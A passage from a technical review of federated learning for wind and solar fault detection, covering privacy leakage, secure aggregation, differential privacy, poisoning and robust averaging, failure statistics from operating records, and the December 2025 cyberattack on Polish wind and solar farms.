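| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% |
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% |

Households were much easier to identify than single records, because weak evidence from many records adds up. N-HiTS, a newer forecasting network, leaked more than the LSTM. It also had wider layers (512 units against 64), but the two networks differ in too many ways to attribute the extra leakage to size alone.

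These figures are for a well-prepared attacker who could train comparison models on data from the targeted households. With data only from other households, the best attacks identified at most 13% of the targeted ones. The models were also trained on pooled data, so the attacker saw only the finished model, not the updates a coordinator would receive.

The risk fell as more households joined the training set and rose as forecasts got longer. A federation of ten operators therefore faces more risk than a phone maker with millions of users. A normal behaviour model that predicts only the current temperature may leak less than these 20-hour forecasts, but Johansson and colleagues did not test one.

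*ZTFed-MAS2S* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a membership test, which tries to tell whether a sample was in the training data, on a federated model that fills gaps in power records from 16 wind farms in Washington State. Half of the 1,000 test samples came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 91.9% of the time. The paper describes the data as real-world, but they may come from a weather model, because their source, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has a well-known simulated dataset for the same years.

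### What a rival could learn about a site

If training data could be recovered from a turbine's power model as well as it was from household meter models, a rival could learn the site's wind speeds and output. Low output in strong wind would suggest a fault or curtailment (a deliberate reduction, often at the grid operator's request). Normal behaviour models reveal less about curtailment and faults because they are trained only on data from normal operation.

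That restriction also leaks information through the data counts that clients report, even without an attack. If a turbine logs 52,560 rows a year but reports 47,304, the coordinator can infer that it was out of normal operation, or its data was missing, for 10% of the year.

Fault classifiers are probably more revealing. Meijer and colleagues cite work showing that an update from an image classifier can reveal the labels of its training examples. In a fault classifier, those labels are the site's fault history. The result comes only from images, but those image classifiers train with the same kind of loss as many fault classifiers. Even without temperature readings, a buyer, an insurer or a competing service firm might find it useful to know that a site has had six gearbox faults.

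### Hiding an update in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the coordinator sums the updates.

In one example, three turbines, A, B and C, train a one-parameter model and get local results of 42, 41 and 46. A and B share a mask of 250, A and C share 610, and B and C share 130. The clients calculate modulo 1,000, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock and −79 becomes 921.

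| Client | Its value | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | + 250 + 610 | 902 |
| B | 41 | − 250 + 130 | 921 |
| C | 46 | − 610 − 130 | 306 |
| Sum | 129 | 0 | 2,129, which wraps to 129 |

The coordinator divides 129 by 3 and gets the correct average, 43. Nobody can learn anything about the turbines from 902, 921 or 306 alone. Clients can hide their data counts in the same way, by sending masked versions of the count and of the count times the update.

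If C loses its connection after the clients have agreed on the masks, the remaining two numbers add up to 1,823, or 823 after wrapping, instead of 83. Practical versions therefore let the remaining clients jointly reconstruct what they need to remove the missing client's masks. Wind farms with poor connections would often need this recovery step.

With only two clients, the method can't hide either client's value from the other. If A holds 42 and B holds 41, the coordinator announces a sum of 83, and A can subtract its own 42 to find B's value. B can find A's value the same way. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because each client needs only the correct sum and its own value. The same happens in a larger group if all members but one pool what they know, so having three clients that belong to two companies is no safer than having two clients.

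Secure aggregation also does not protect the finished model. Johansson and colleagues needed only the model's forecasts for their membership tests, and masks would not change those forecasts.

### What ε and δ promise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including the finished model. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ) differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and any set S of possible results,

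Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1, adding or removing one unit, which might be a record or a client, can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.72, apart from the small allowance δ. A membership test on an even mix of members and non-members can then be right at most 73% of the time.

Clients usually get there in two steps. They first shrink any update that exceeds a fixed length, which caps the influence of one unit. Then they, or the coordinator, add random noise from a bell curve. The standard formula for its spread is

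σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one unit can change the result. Li, Wang and colleagues multiply this by the number of communication rounds, ten in their case, because every round reveals a bit more. The table shows what the noise did to their wind model, with δ fixed at 0.0001. Quality is relative to the model without noise.

| ε | Quality of the filled-in data | Membership test correct |
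|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 91.9% |
| 60 | 98.8% | 87.8% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| 30 | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| 20 | 82.4% | 59.2% |

They chose ε = 40 as a compromise, though the test still succeeds four times out of five at that setting. Even at ε = 20, where the test did little better than guessing, the mathematical guarantee is practically worthless because it lets a probability change by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. A better test might still succeed at that noise level. The usual proof of the noise formula also covers only ε up to 1.

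Meijer and colleagues give a reason not to rely on one test. Noise raised the first-day error of their own attack on a fully connected network from almost zero to 0.59. An older attack, which used a model trained on noisy updates, still reached an error of 0.22, equivalent to every value being about 25% too high.

### One reading or one operator

Li, Wang and colleagues add noise to protect single records. Their formula sets Δ to twice the maximum length of the parameters divided by the client's number of records, so a farm with 50,000 records adds only 1/50,000 of the noise needed to hide all its data. This assumes that no single record changes the trained model's parameters by more than Δ, which ordinary neural-network training doesn't guarantee.

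Even a sound guarantee for one record would do little to protect an operator. A bearing that runs hot for 14 days leaves 2,016 ten-minute readings. If ε is 1 for each reading, the ε for all of them together is 2,016, which gives no meaningful protection. Overlapping training examples weaken the guarantee further. The Bern LSTM takes in 144 readings at a time, so one reading can appear in 144 examples, and hiding one of those examples doesn't hide the reading.

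Operators mostly want to hide their output, their fault history or perhaps the fact that they took part. To hide these, the unit of privacy protection has to be the whole client.

### Ten clients or ten thousand

The noise needed to protect a whole client doesn't depend on the number of clients. If each update has a maximum length of 1 and the coordinator adds noise to the sum for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ = 4.84 for each parameter. Averaging the updates divides this noise by the number of clients.

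In a model with 28,000 parameters, about as many as the Bern LSTM has, an update of length 1 changes a typical parameter by 1/√28,000, or about 0.006.

| | 10,000 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sum | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Noise in the average | 0.00048 | 0.48 |
| Typical change in a parameter | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Noise compared with the change | 8% | about 8,100% |

A model can be trained across ten thousand phones with this much noise, but with ten operators the noise in a single round is about 80 times as large as what the model is supposed to learn. Cutting the noise a thousandfold would restore the 8% but leave no meaningful privacy guarantee.

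A smaller model would help, because the same length would be spread over fewer parameters. The solar array classifier that Liu and colleagues tested has about 900 parameters, so a typical change to one parameter would be 0.033. With ten clients, the noise would still be nearly 15 times as large.

The figures in the table also apply only if the clients trust the coordinator to add the noise. If each client adds the full amount before sending its update, the noise in the average rises further, to 1.5 per parameter for ten clients. Secure aggregation can avoid this extra noise, because each client can then add a small share and only the sum needs the full amount.

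An operator could increase the number of clients by counting each turbine as one. That would protect individual turbines but not the company, whose hundred turbines might all reveal the same maintenance problem.

### The ε = 1.0 claim for AF2D

Irfan and colleagues state a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1.0 for AF2D, the wind-turbine method that reached 91.3% accuracy on 35 short vibration recordings. They don't say whether the guarantee protects one recording, one turbine or one wind farm. They mention Gaussian noise, which requires a δ for this kind of guarantee, but they don't give one. Their algorithm has no step that limits the length of an update or adds noise, and their parameter tables list no noise level.

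The 91.3% therefore appears to be the accuracy without noise. A separate comparison method with privacy noise reached 87.2% on the same data, but the paper doesn't give its ε either. The paper says that reducing ε from 1.0 to 0.8 could lower accuracy by another 1.5 to 2.5 points, but again doesn't describe the noise.

A real guarantee at this level would be hard to combine with such high accuracy. There are only six clients, so protecting a whole client would run into the problem in the table above. Protecting a single recording is also hard, because a healthy turbine has only five and each is a fifth of that client's data.

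Irfan and colleagues suggest secure multi-party computation or encrypted aggregation to push ε below 1 while keeping accuracy above 90%. These techniques hide individual updates from the coordinator but don't on their own lower ε, which depends on how much the result reveals.

AF2D also weights clients by how much their data has changed since the previous round, measured with 50-bin histograms. In the published algorithm, this comparison comes after the clients finish training. If the coordinator makes the comparison, it needs a summary of each client's raw data, and that summary would also need protection.

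### A model that fails only when it matters

In poisoning, a client can damage the joint model, whether through an attack or just a faulty sensor. Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse, so somebody will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input.

Mitra and colleagues tested five types of attack, including a backdoor in the fault classifier, on their four-client federation of simulated jet engines. The table gives the results for plain federated averaging.

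| Test data | F1 of the fault classifier |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.891 |
| With the trigger | 0.093 |

The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time. On ordinary test data, the poisoned model's scores were indistinguishable from a clean model's, so a team monitoring only those scores would have missed the attack. A turbine classifier with such a backdoor could keep diagnosing icing and generator faults correctly while reporting a failing gearbox as healthy.

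The trigger has to appear in the plant's own measurements, so the danger depends partly on whether an attacker can also influence them. The protection system would still work, as it would with any missed fault. But if the model had been right about everything else, the operator might have stopped checking for faults in other ways.

More ordinary testing won't solve this. A good accuracy test should hold out whole farms, but even that would miss a trigger that doesn't occur in those farms' records.

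### Robust averaging and honest outliers

Robust averaging limits how far a few strange updates can pull the joint model. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, while the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five farms each report a healthy bearing temperature, and four of them send 48, 49, 50 and 51 °C.

| Fifth farm | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
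|---|---|---|---|
| False value of 500 °C | 139.6 | 50 | 50 |
| Honest value of 30 °C, from a cooler bearing design | 45.6 | 49 | 49 |

Both robust rules remove the false value, but they also leave the honest farm's data with almost no influence. The resulting joint model is 19 °C too high for that farm, which already had a poor model with the plain mean.

In *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual robust rules assume similar data at all clients, but airlines fly different routes, which affects their sensor readings. The same objection applies to wind farms in different climates.

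In the wind study *ZTFed-MAS2S*, some clients sent updates in which 20% of the parameters had the wrong sign. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the trimmed mean discarded honest updates. Another rule, Multi-Krum, keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, but the share of bad clients had to be set in advance. Their own method measures how similar the clients' updates are, excludes clients with low trust scores and takes the median of the remaining updates. With 16 farms, half of them sending bad updates, its error was 28% lower than the trimmed mean's and 17% lower than Multi-Krum's.

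That comparison put the trimmed mean at a disadvantage. By default only eight farms took part in each round, and a 10% trim removes at most one value from each end, which isn't enough to handle four bad updates. When half the clients are bad, similarity also can't show which half is honest. Because the method bases trust on similarity, an honest farm with unusual turbines might have its updates ignored here too. All 16 farms were in one state, so the experiment hardly tested this.

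*Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for falsified grid measurements that gives less weight to clients far from the average. But the printed formula makes the weight proportional to the distance, so if three clients are 1, 1 and 8 units from the average, the outlier gets 80% of the weight. Either the description or the formula must be wrong. If the method follows the formula, it would amplify a false update instead of limiting it.

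Krum, the simpler version of Multi-Krum, is also limited in small federations. With four clients, Mitra and colleagues could set it to tolerate only one attacker, so it cannot handle a company that controls two of the four.

Landau and colleagues propose judging models by their performance instead of their distance from the average. In the most thorough version, the server sends every airline's model to all the airlines, and each airline reports the models' errors on its own validation data. Models that do well get more weight. With simulated engine data, joint training beat local training for five of the six airlines.

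Scoring models on their predictions can keep an unusual but accurate model from being rejected. It can't do much for the farm with the 30 °C bearings, whose model is accurate only on that farm's data and would score badly elsewhere. A model with a backdoor would also pass, since it does well on ordinary data.

### Hiding updates while checking them

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust averaging. Computing a median requires the individual values, but the coordinator in the masking example has only the masked values 902, 921 and 306, whose median is meaningless. If client C had sent a false value of 460 instead of 46, the sum would have been 543, and nobody could have told from the masked values which client was responsible. The scoring by Landau and colleagues conflicts with secrecy even more, because it shows each airline's model to its competitors. The server doesn't tell them whose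 model they are scoring, but with only six airlines they might guess.

One compromise is to hide updates within groups, so that the coordinator sees only one sum per group and takes the median of the group averages. Ten operators could form groups of three, three and four. The median of three averages can tolerate one bad group, but each operator is hidden among only two or three others, and an attacker's honest group partners also lose their influence. Smaller groups would allow a better median, but in a group of two, neither operator's update is hidden from the other.

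Clients could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update doesn't exceed a maximum length without revealing the update itself. If the maximum is 1 and there are ten clients with equal weight, no client can contribute more than 0.1 to the average in one round. This prevents attacks that rely on a huge update, but an attacker could still move the model gradually over many rounds, and a backdoor may not need a large update.

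Li, Wang and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs differently, to show that each farm has added the required noise. Their server decrypts the individual noisy updates so that it can compare them and take a median. The noise is supposed to protect the farms in place of secure aggregation, but at ε = 40 it protects them poorly. The verification equation printed in the paper also proves less than claimed. It confirms that the farm knows the secret number from which it should have generated the noise, but does not show that the update contains that noise.

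Proving that the training calculation was done correctly cannot show that the training data was accurate. A wind farm operator who labels a worn gearbox as healthy can still train the model correctly, add the required noise and pass every check.

Clients can also test the joint model instead of one another's updates, so no one needs to see an individual update. In the basic scheme by Landau and colleagues, each airline runs the joint model on its own validation data and reports only the total error. The server needs only the sum of these errors, so secure aggregation could hide the individual errors as well. Clients could then reject a joint model that had become worse, or keep their own, as in the solar method by Liu and colleagues. However, this test can't identify the client that caused the damage. Like the solar method, it also can't show a client whether the model has become worse at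 detecting faults that the client has never had.

Several servers run by different companies could also compute the median jointly on encrypted values, so that none of them sees an update. This takes more computing and communication, though probably not too much for ten operators with small models. It also requires that the companies not secretly work together. Even then, using the median would still let the other farms' updates override the one from the farm with the cooler bearings.

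## Operating records: how far better models reduce failures and hazards

Joint training exposes operators to data leaks and tampering, so it has to prevent enough failures to be worth the risk. A lower prediction error prevents a failure only if it leads to an earlier alarm and technicians find the right fault and repair it before the part breaks. It improves safety only if that failure could have hurt someone. Most experiments on recorded data measure only prediction error, so evidence for the later steps has to come from maintenance records and inspections.

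### What fails, and how often

*Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines* (Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses maintenance reports from 1,089 turbines in seven European countries, covering more than 4,200 turbine-years between 2006 and 2024. Most of the researchers were at the German institute Fraunhofer IWES. They counted a failure whenever technicians had to replace a component. Onshore turbines averaged 3.3 failures a year and offshore turbines 4.3, but offshore turbines are larger and failed less often per megawatt. The repair times in the table run from when technicians arrived at an offshore turbine to when they left.

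| Subsystem | Onshore failures per MW and year | Offshore failures per MW and year | Repair time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch system (turns the blades) | 0.314 | 0.164 | 3.3 |
| Control system | 0.255 | 0.127 | 2.7 |
| Drive train (includes gearbox and main bearing) | 0.228 | 0.092 | 7.6 |
| Power converter | 0.223 | 0.124 | 4.2 |
| Generator system | 0.121 | 0.084 | 2.9 |
| Yaw system (turns the turbine into the wind) | 0.085 | 0.078 | 2.9 |
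| Lifting gear | 0.025 | 0.126 | 2.8 |
| Transformer | 0.025 | 0.008 | 4.3 |
| Whole turbine | 1.729 | 1.088 | 2.7 |

Gearbox bearings, the usual subject of federated temperature models, are part of the drive train, which was involved in about 13% of onshore failures and 8% of offshore ones. A better model of bearing temperature does not help detect faults in pitch motors or control boards. Drive-train failures matter out of proportion to their number, though, because they accounted for 83% of the offshore replacements that needed a jack-up vessel, a ship that stands on the seabed on legs while its crane lifts heavy parts.

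SPARTA, which pools performance data from UK offshore wind farm operators, counts these heavy repairs separately. *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026) gives 0.09 major repairs per turbine per year across 31 farms with 1,947 turbines, and 63 outages per turbine in the year to March 2025, up from 26 two years earlier. Depending on the definition of failure, an offshore turbine therefore fails once in 11 years, four times a year or more than once a week. A claim that a model cut failures by 20% needs to include the definition used.

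They would also have to rule out other causes. Walgern and colleagues found that one offshore manufacturer's turbines failed 1.6 to 2.4 times as often per megawatt as those of the other three manufacturers. In one turbine type they followed over time, failures were frequent in the first years, least frequent in years 5 to 8 and more frequent again from year 9. Failures might therefore fall at a farm that joined a federation in its fourth year even if the model had no effect.

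### What the downtime adds up to

An average offshore repair takes less than three hours once technicians are on the turbine, but a major fault stops the turbine for 28 days, according to Yardley and colleagues. Most of that time presumably goes to waiting for parts, suitable weather and a vessel. *Condition monitoring of wind turbine drivetrains* (Kestel, Chesterman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which mechanical and electrical parts failed about equally often, but mechanical failures caused more than 75% of the downtime.

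An average turbine needs 0.09 major repairs a year and is down for 28 days for each, so it loses 2.5 days a year, or 0.7% of its time. The SPARTA report also gives a mean of 1,000 hours of downtime per component fixed, which would raise the loss to about 1%. UK offshore farms lost over 8% of their potential production to grid curtailment in 2024, much more than a model could save even by eliminating all of this downtime.

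The report's figure of 3,277 MWh lost per major fault is hard to reconcile with 28 days of downtime. SPARTA's average turbine has a capacity of about 3.9 MW, so in 28 days it could produce only about 2,600 MWh at full power, or about 1,050 MWh at the 40% capacity factor of 2024–25. The reported figure might be right if the faults were concentrated in much larger turbines or if it covers whole repair campaigns.

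These numbers apply only to wind, so solar operators can't use them to estimate how often an inverter or a string will fail. The energy lost to a fault also varies greatly within a solar plant. A string of 22 panels of about 100 watts each produces about 2 kW in full sun. With 1,200 full-sun hours a year, a plant that loses one string loses about 7 kWh a day. A failed central inverter can stop hundreds of strings.

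### How much warning operators get

The SCADA system that Gigoni and colleagues tested in Italy and Romania gave at most two months' warning. Vibration sensors should detect mechanical faults earlier. In *Leveraging signal processing and machine learning for automated fault detection*, Jamil, Peeters and colleagues (2025) tested vibration-based normal behaviour models, without federated learning, on an offshore wind farm with more than 50 turbines. For ten of these turbines, they compared the alarms with what engineers found when they looked inside the drive train with a borescope, a camera on a thin tube.

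| | Model raised an alarm | Model raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection confirmed a fault | 19 | 0 |
| No confirmed fault | 30 | 61 |

The model caught all 19 confirmed faults, but only 39% of its alarms matched a confirmed fault, and it flagged a third of the components that had none. Some of the unconfirmed alarms may have come from early faults that the inspection could not yet confirm, or from the vibrations of a damaged part nearby. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain, because a model that missed one fault in seven would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 19.

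The confirmed damage developed in different ways. In one generator, a few vibration indicators changed first and others followed as the fault got worse. A planetary gear stage with dented teeth gave less warning, because many indicators changed at about the same time. Jamil and colleagues removed the dates from their plots for confidentiality, so the plots don't show how many days of warning the operator had.

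The method is also deliberately slow to flag faults. The sensors record ten seconds of vibration every two or three days, and the method evaluates each indicator over a 60-day window that contains about 25 measurements. A window counts as faulty only if roughly eight measurements look faulty, which takes about three weeks. The method then discards any faulty period shorter than a month. This removes many chance alarms, but if a fault took two months from first sign to breakdown, little time would remain to act.

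Offshore operators need that time because jack-up vessels are scarce and installers of new wind farms often book them well in advance. Most major repairs take place in summer and autumn, while most of the downtime from these faults falls in winter. Two months' notice in November may help an operator order a gearbox and reduce the load on the old one, but it doesn't guarantee a vessel or calm seas in January.

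### Ten faults among 1,000 turbines

At the SPARTA rate, 1,000 offshore turbines need 90 major repairs a year. If each fault is visible in the data for about six weeks, about ten turbines have a developing fault at any moment. A model that detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy turbines gives 9 true alarms and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. The table shows the effect of halving the misses, the false alarms or both.

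| Model | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Half the misses | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Half the false alarms | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 65% |
| Half of both | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 66% |

Halving the missed faults avoids half a miss, while halving the false alarms avoids about five needless inspections. The two improvements are worth the same if a missed fault costs about ten times as much as a needless inspection. For an offshore gearbox, the ratio is probably far higher, so the operator should accept extra false alarms to catch more faults. For a single solar string that loses 7 kWh a day, avoiding false alarms may be worth more, because a technician's trip can cost more than weeks of lost output.

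A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. If each healthy turbine has a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, 990 healthy turbines produce about 515 a year. A model that catches 90% of the 90 faults that year raises 81 true alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. Staff who find nothing in six out of seven inspections may well start to ignore the alarms, which would make the detection rate irrelevant.

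The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how common faults are. In the test by Jamil and colleagues, 17% of components had a confirmed fault. If only ten in 1,000 components were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, their model would catch all ten but raise about 326 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Their summary score, a weighted precision of 89%, doesn't reflect this problem because healthy components dominate it.

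### From an alarm to an avoided failure

An alarm helps only if it leads to the right repair. Some of the vibration indicators that Jamil and colleagues used show which sensor detected a change but not what is wrong, so someone still has to inspect the machine. Walgern and colleagues recall that researchers spent years blaming converter failures mainly on repeated heating and cooling, until field data and damaged parts showed that climate-driven corrosion and insulation problems mattered more. A model could have predicted those failures correctly while operators kept fixing the wrong cause.

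Kestel and colleagues say the main benefit of monitoring major components is turning a possible full replacement into a repair up in the tower. They also point to a gap between academic work and field use, particularly in predicting how long a damaged part will last. Operators want these predictions so they can combine several repairs in one crane rental or vessel trip.

No wind or solar fleet appears to have published how many failures it avoided through federated learning. A rough calculation suggests the number would be small. Suppose half of the 90 major faults a year among 1,000 turbines develop slowly enough to detect, joint training raises detection of these from 70% to 80%, and technicians act in time on half of the extra alarms. Federated learning would then prevent about two major failures a year (90 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5). Only the 90 comes from operating records, and the other inputs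 are guesses that a field trial would have to replace with measurements.

Getting a usable model sooner at a new site, after 18 days instead of 84 in the three-farm experiment, offers even less benefit. At the average SPARTA rate, 100 turbines need about 1.6 major repairs in the 66 days saved, so a perfect model could prevent one or two, and only once per site. The number is probably lower, because Yardley and colleagues found relatively few major repairs in the first three years of a turbine's life.

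Counting avoided failures is difficult because nobody can tell whether a part that technicians replaced early would have broken. A trial could instead use the joint model on some turbines and a local model on others, then compare their major repairs. Each group would need about 3,900 turbine-years for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in major repairs at the usual 5% significance level. If SPARTA's members split all their turbines into two equal groups, the trial would take four years, and longer if faults clustered by farm. A trial that counted smaller failures would take less time because they are more common, but it would provide less evidence about gearboxes and even less about safety.

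### Lost output and harm to people

Walgern et al. and Yardley et al. report figures on broken parts, lost output and maintenance work, but they don't count injuries, fires or collapses. Most of the failures they count probably endangered nobody.

Some monitoring tracks only power output. In *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Buchberg and Nielsen (2025) used data from the manufacturer Vestas to look for turbines whose output fell over time relative to a model of healthy operation. Performance declined in 24 of the 35 turbines, improved in seven and didn't change significantly in four. Worn blade edges are a likely cause of the declines, but the data had no event logs, so the researchers couldn't link them to particular damage or repairs. Finding such losses is worth money to an operator, but it isn't evidence of greater safety.

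The pitch system, which controls the forces on the rotor by changing the angle of the blades, is the component most clearly linked to catastrophe. Kestel and colleagues warn that its failure can have catastrophic results, although it usually costs less in maintenance and downtime than a failed gearbox or generator. The pitch system also failed most often in the Fraunhofer data, accounting for 18% of failures onshore and 15% offshore. Federated studies have concentrated on bearing temperature, power and icing. Icing matters for safety because a turning blade can throw ice, but results on pitch faults would strengthen a safety case for joint training.

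Repairs are themselves risky because technicians have to climb, work near high voltages and, offshore, step from a moving vessel onto a ladder. SPARTA counts a technician boarding and later leaving a turbine as one transfer, and it recorded 67 transfers per turbine in 2024–25. The monthly average has fallen from 11 in 2014–15 to six or fewer in each of the last four years. Yardley and colleagues credit more mature maintenance strategies and operators' attention to safety, but their figures don't show how much monitoring contributed.

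Better fault detection has a limited effect on the number of maintenance trips. In the Fraunhofer offshore data, replacing failed components accounted for only 20% of maintenance visits, other corrective work for 31% and preventive work for 49%. A technician still has to visit a turbine to repair a fault found early, though the operator can choose a calm day and combine the job with others. The 515 false alarms a year in the weekly example, with 2.5 technicians sent to each, would add about 1,300 technician transfers to the 67,000 that 1,000 turbines already need. Replacing routine inspections with monitoring would reduce trips the most, but an operator would need to be very confident in the model to do that.

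Lost output is an even poorer measure of danger in solar plants. A short circuit that fails to blow the fuse in weak sunlight may barely reduce output, yet it can heat a connection and start a fire. The technician who goes to look for it risks an electric shock, because a string of panels stays live in daylight even after the inverter has shut down. The healthy 22-panel string in the earlier solar example reaches 473 volts, which is easily enough to kill. A false alarm therefore creates a small risk of shock with no safety benefit.

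### Sharing records through a trusted party

Competitors have shared failure records for years without federated learning, by giving them to an organisation they all trust. They do so because major failures are rare. Jacquet (2026), in *Climate-Aware Reliability Modeling of Wind Turbine Major Components*, explains that reliable failure rates require data from many sites. Three such databases show how the arrangement works:

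- **SPARTA (UK, offshore).** Operators submit up to 159 performance figures every month, with published definitions so that everyone counts the same way. SPARTA aggregates and anonymises them, and members can compare their own farms with more than 500 benchmarks. The research centre that runs it, ORE Catapult's *SPARTA* page explains, sees itself as a trusted custodian of highly sensitive data.
- **WInD-Pool (Germany).** Operators send operation and maintenance records in a common format to the research institute Fraunhofer IEE, which holds them in trust, checks them and returns anonymous benchmarks. Fraunhofer IEE's *WInD-Pool* page dates the funded project to 2016–2019 and lists the insurer Munich Re among its partners.
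- **WinNER (US, onshore).** EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, collects anonymised data on turbine health. The database covered about 12 GW when Reuters Events' *Turbine data sharing gains momentum as owners seek edge* appeared.

These databases settle what counts as a failure, which federated learning leaves open. Federated averaging can combine the models of two operators who label the same worn bearing differently, but the joint model will learn from contradictory labels. Operators who pool their records can agree on definitions first and have the records checked. They can also use the results immediately, for example to see whether their gearboxes fail more often than those at similar farms.

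Monthly benchmarks can't replace a fault-detection model, however, because they don't contain the ten-minute temperatures from which a model learns what a healthy bearing looks like. A trusted party could also hold those readings and train a model on the pooled data. Federated learning avoids that central store, which would expose the records of many companies at once if someone broke in.

Aggregation does little to hide individual data in small groups, whatever the method. SPARTA's breakdown by manufacturer shows 18 farms with turbines from one company, 11 from another and only one from a third. A benchmark for that third manufacturer would be the one farm's figures. Secure aggregation has the same weakness with two clients.

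Measured evidence for the benefits of pooling is also limited. A brochure from Fraunhofer IEE (2015) estimates that pooling could save up to 1% of maintenance costs after the expense of taking part, but this figure was calculated under what the institute called conservative assumptions, not observed. EPRI Journal's *A new web-based tool named WinNER uses reliability data* states that unplanned faults and downtime can account for over 60% of maintenance costs for onshore turbines. The potential saving is therefore larger, but neither a database nor a federated model prevents these faults by itself.

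The two approaches could work together. A pool could provide common failure definitions and repair outcomes, while the operators keep their ten-minute data and train a joint model. The organisation that runs the pool could also coordinate the training and compare the model's alarms with confirmed repairs at farms that took no part in the training.

### Federated learning in the field

In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection: A Case of Real-World Energy Storage Deployment*, Wang, Chen and Dobre (2022) trained a joint model to find abnormal batteries across several storage systems, because each system had too few examples of anomalies. The model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on healthy batteries reconstructs healthy readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The "deployment" in the title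 is of energy storage, so the title does not show that federated learning is already in use at energy plants.

Their main concern was unreliable connections. If part of the model is lost in transmission, the damaged autoencoder reconstructs everything badly and tends to classify all measurements as anomalies, so the false-alarm rate rises towards 100%. To reduce the damage, they shuffle the parameters before sending them and restore the order afterwards. If a model has ten layers of 100 parameters each and sends one layer per message, losing a message without shuffling wipes out a whole layer. With shuffling, the same loss removes about ten parameters from each layer, and the model is much more likely to still work.

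Remote wind farms and solar plants face the same problem. Solving it makes deployment more practical but does not show that the resulting alarms prevent battery failures. A related Canadian project with the battery company KORE Power, listed by Mitacs, is meant to let storage systems jointly estimate battery health without sharing measurements. This is intended to help the company replace batteries in time, but that benefit has not yet been demonstrated.

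The most relevant wind project, FleetCM4Wind, has only just received funding. Tampere University's *DARES group receives the 2026 Academy Project funding for resilient federated learning* announces €582,026 from the Research Council of Finland for the project, which focuses on monitoring the condition of turbines across scattered wind farms. The researchers plan to develop methods that scale to large fleets, withstand disruptions and let operators train shared diagnostic models without exchanging raw data. If they also record which alarms led to a confirmed fault, how much notice each alarm gave and how technicians responded, operators could begin to use measurements instead of guesses when calculating avoided failures.

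## Cyberattacks and simultaneous shutdowns at real plants

Keeping operation data on site can protect a plant only from attacks that use that data. In real attacks that have been investigated, intruders relied mainly on weak passwords and network connections, and a single weakness sometimes affected many sites at once. Solar plants have also shut down together without an attack, because their inverters shared a flaw. A fault-detection model installed across a fleet could also give its plants a shared flaw.

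### The attack on 30 Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, cyberattacks in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyber incidents, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because the attackers' only aim was to destroy.

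At the farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each farm to the grid. These substations usually have no staff on site, and the distribution system operator (the regional grid company) uses them to monitor and control the farms. Every site had an internet-facing remote-access device that required only a password to log in. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen account may have given the attackers access to several farms. Once inside, they found many devices that still had their factory passwords.

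| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal units | Pass measurements and commands between the substation and the grid company | Corrupted their software or deleted their files |
| Serial converters | Connect older devices to the network | Reset them and locked the owners out |
| Operator computers | Show staff the state of the substation | Wiped files at some sites |
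| Protection relays | Detect and isolate electrical faults | Deleted system files in two cases |
| Firewalls | Control remote access | Reset them, which also erased traces |

Without the remote terminal units, the grid company could no longer monitor the farms or send them commands. The farms kept generating because these units only handle communication and remote control, and a turbine or inverter can run on its own controller. PV Tech's *What solar asset owners need to know about cybersecurity and NIS2 compliance* puts the losses at tens of thousands of euros per plant, for destroyed equipment and weeks of manual operation on site. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

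The damaged relays are the most worrying detail for safety, because a short circuit at either of those two substations would have had to trip backup protection instead. A protection system keeps working when a monitoring model is wrong, but not when an intruder logs in and deletes its files.

A fault-detection model would probably have detected nothing, because the turbines and panels had no faults. Intrusion-detection software would have had more evidence to work with, since the attackers changed settings on operator computers at some farms three weeks before the attack. At the large heat and power plant, security software watched decoy files for changes and stopped the wiping on more than 100 machines. Some operator computers at the farms survived because they had a different password.

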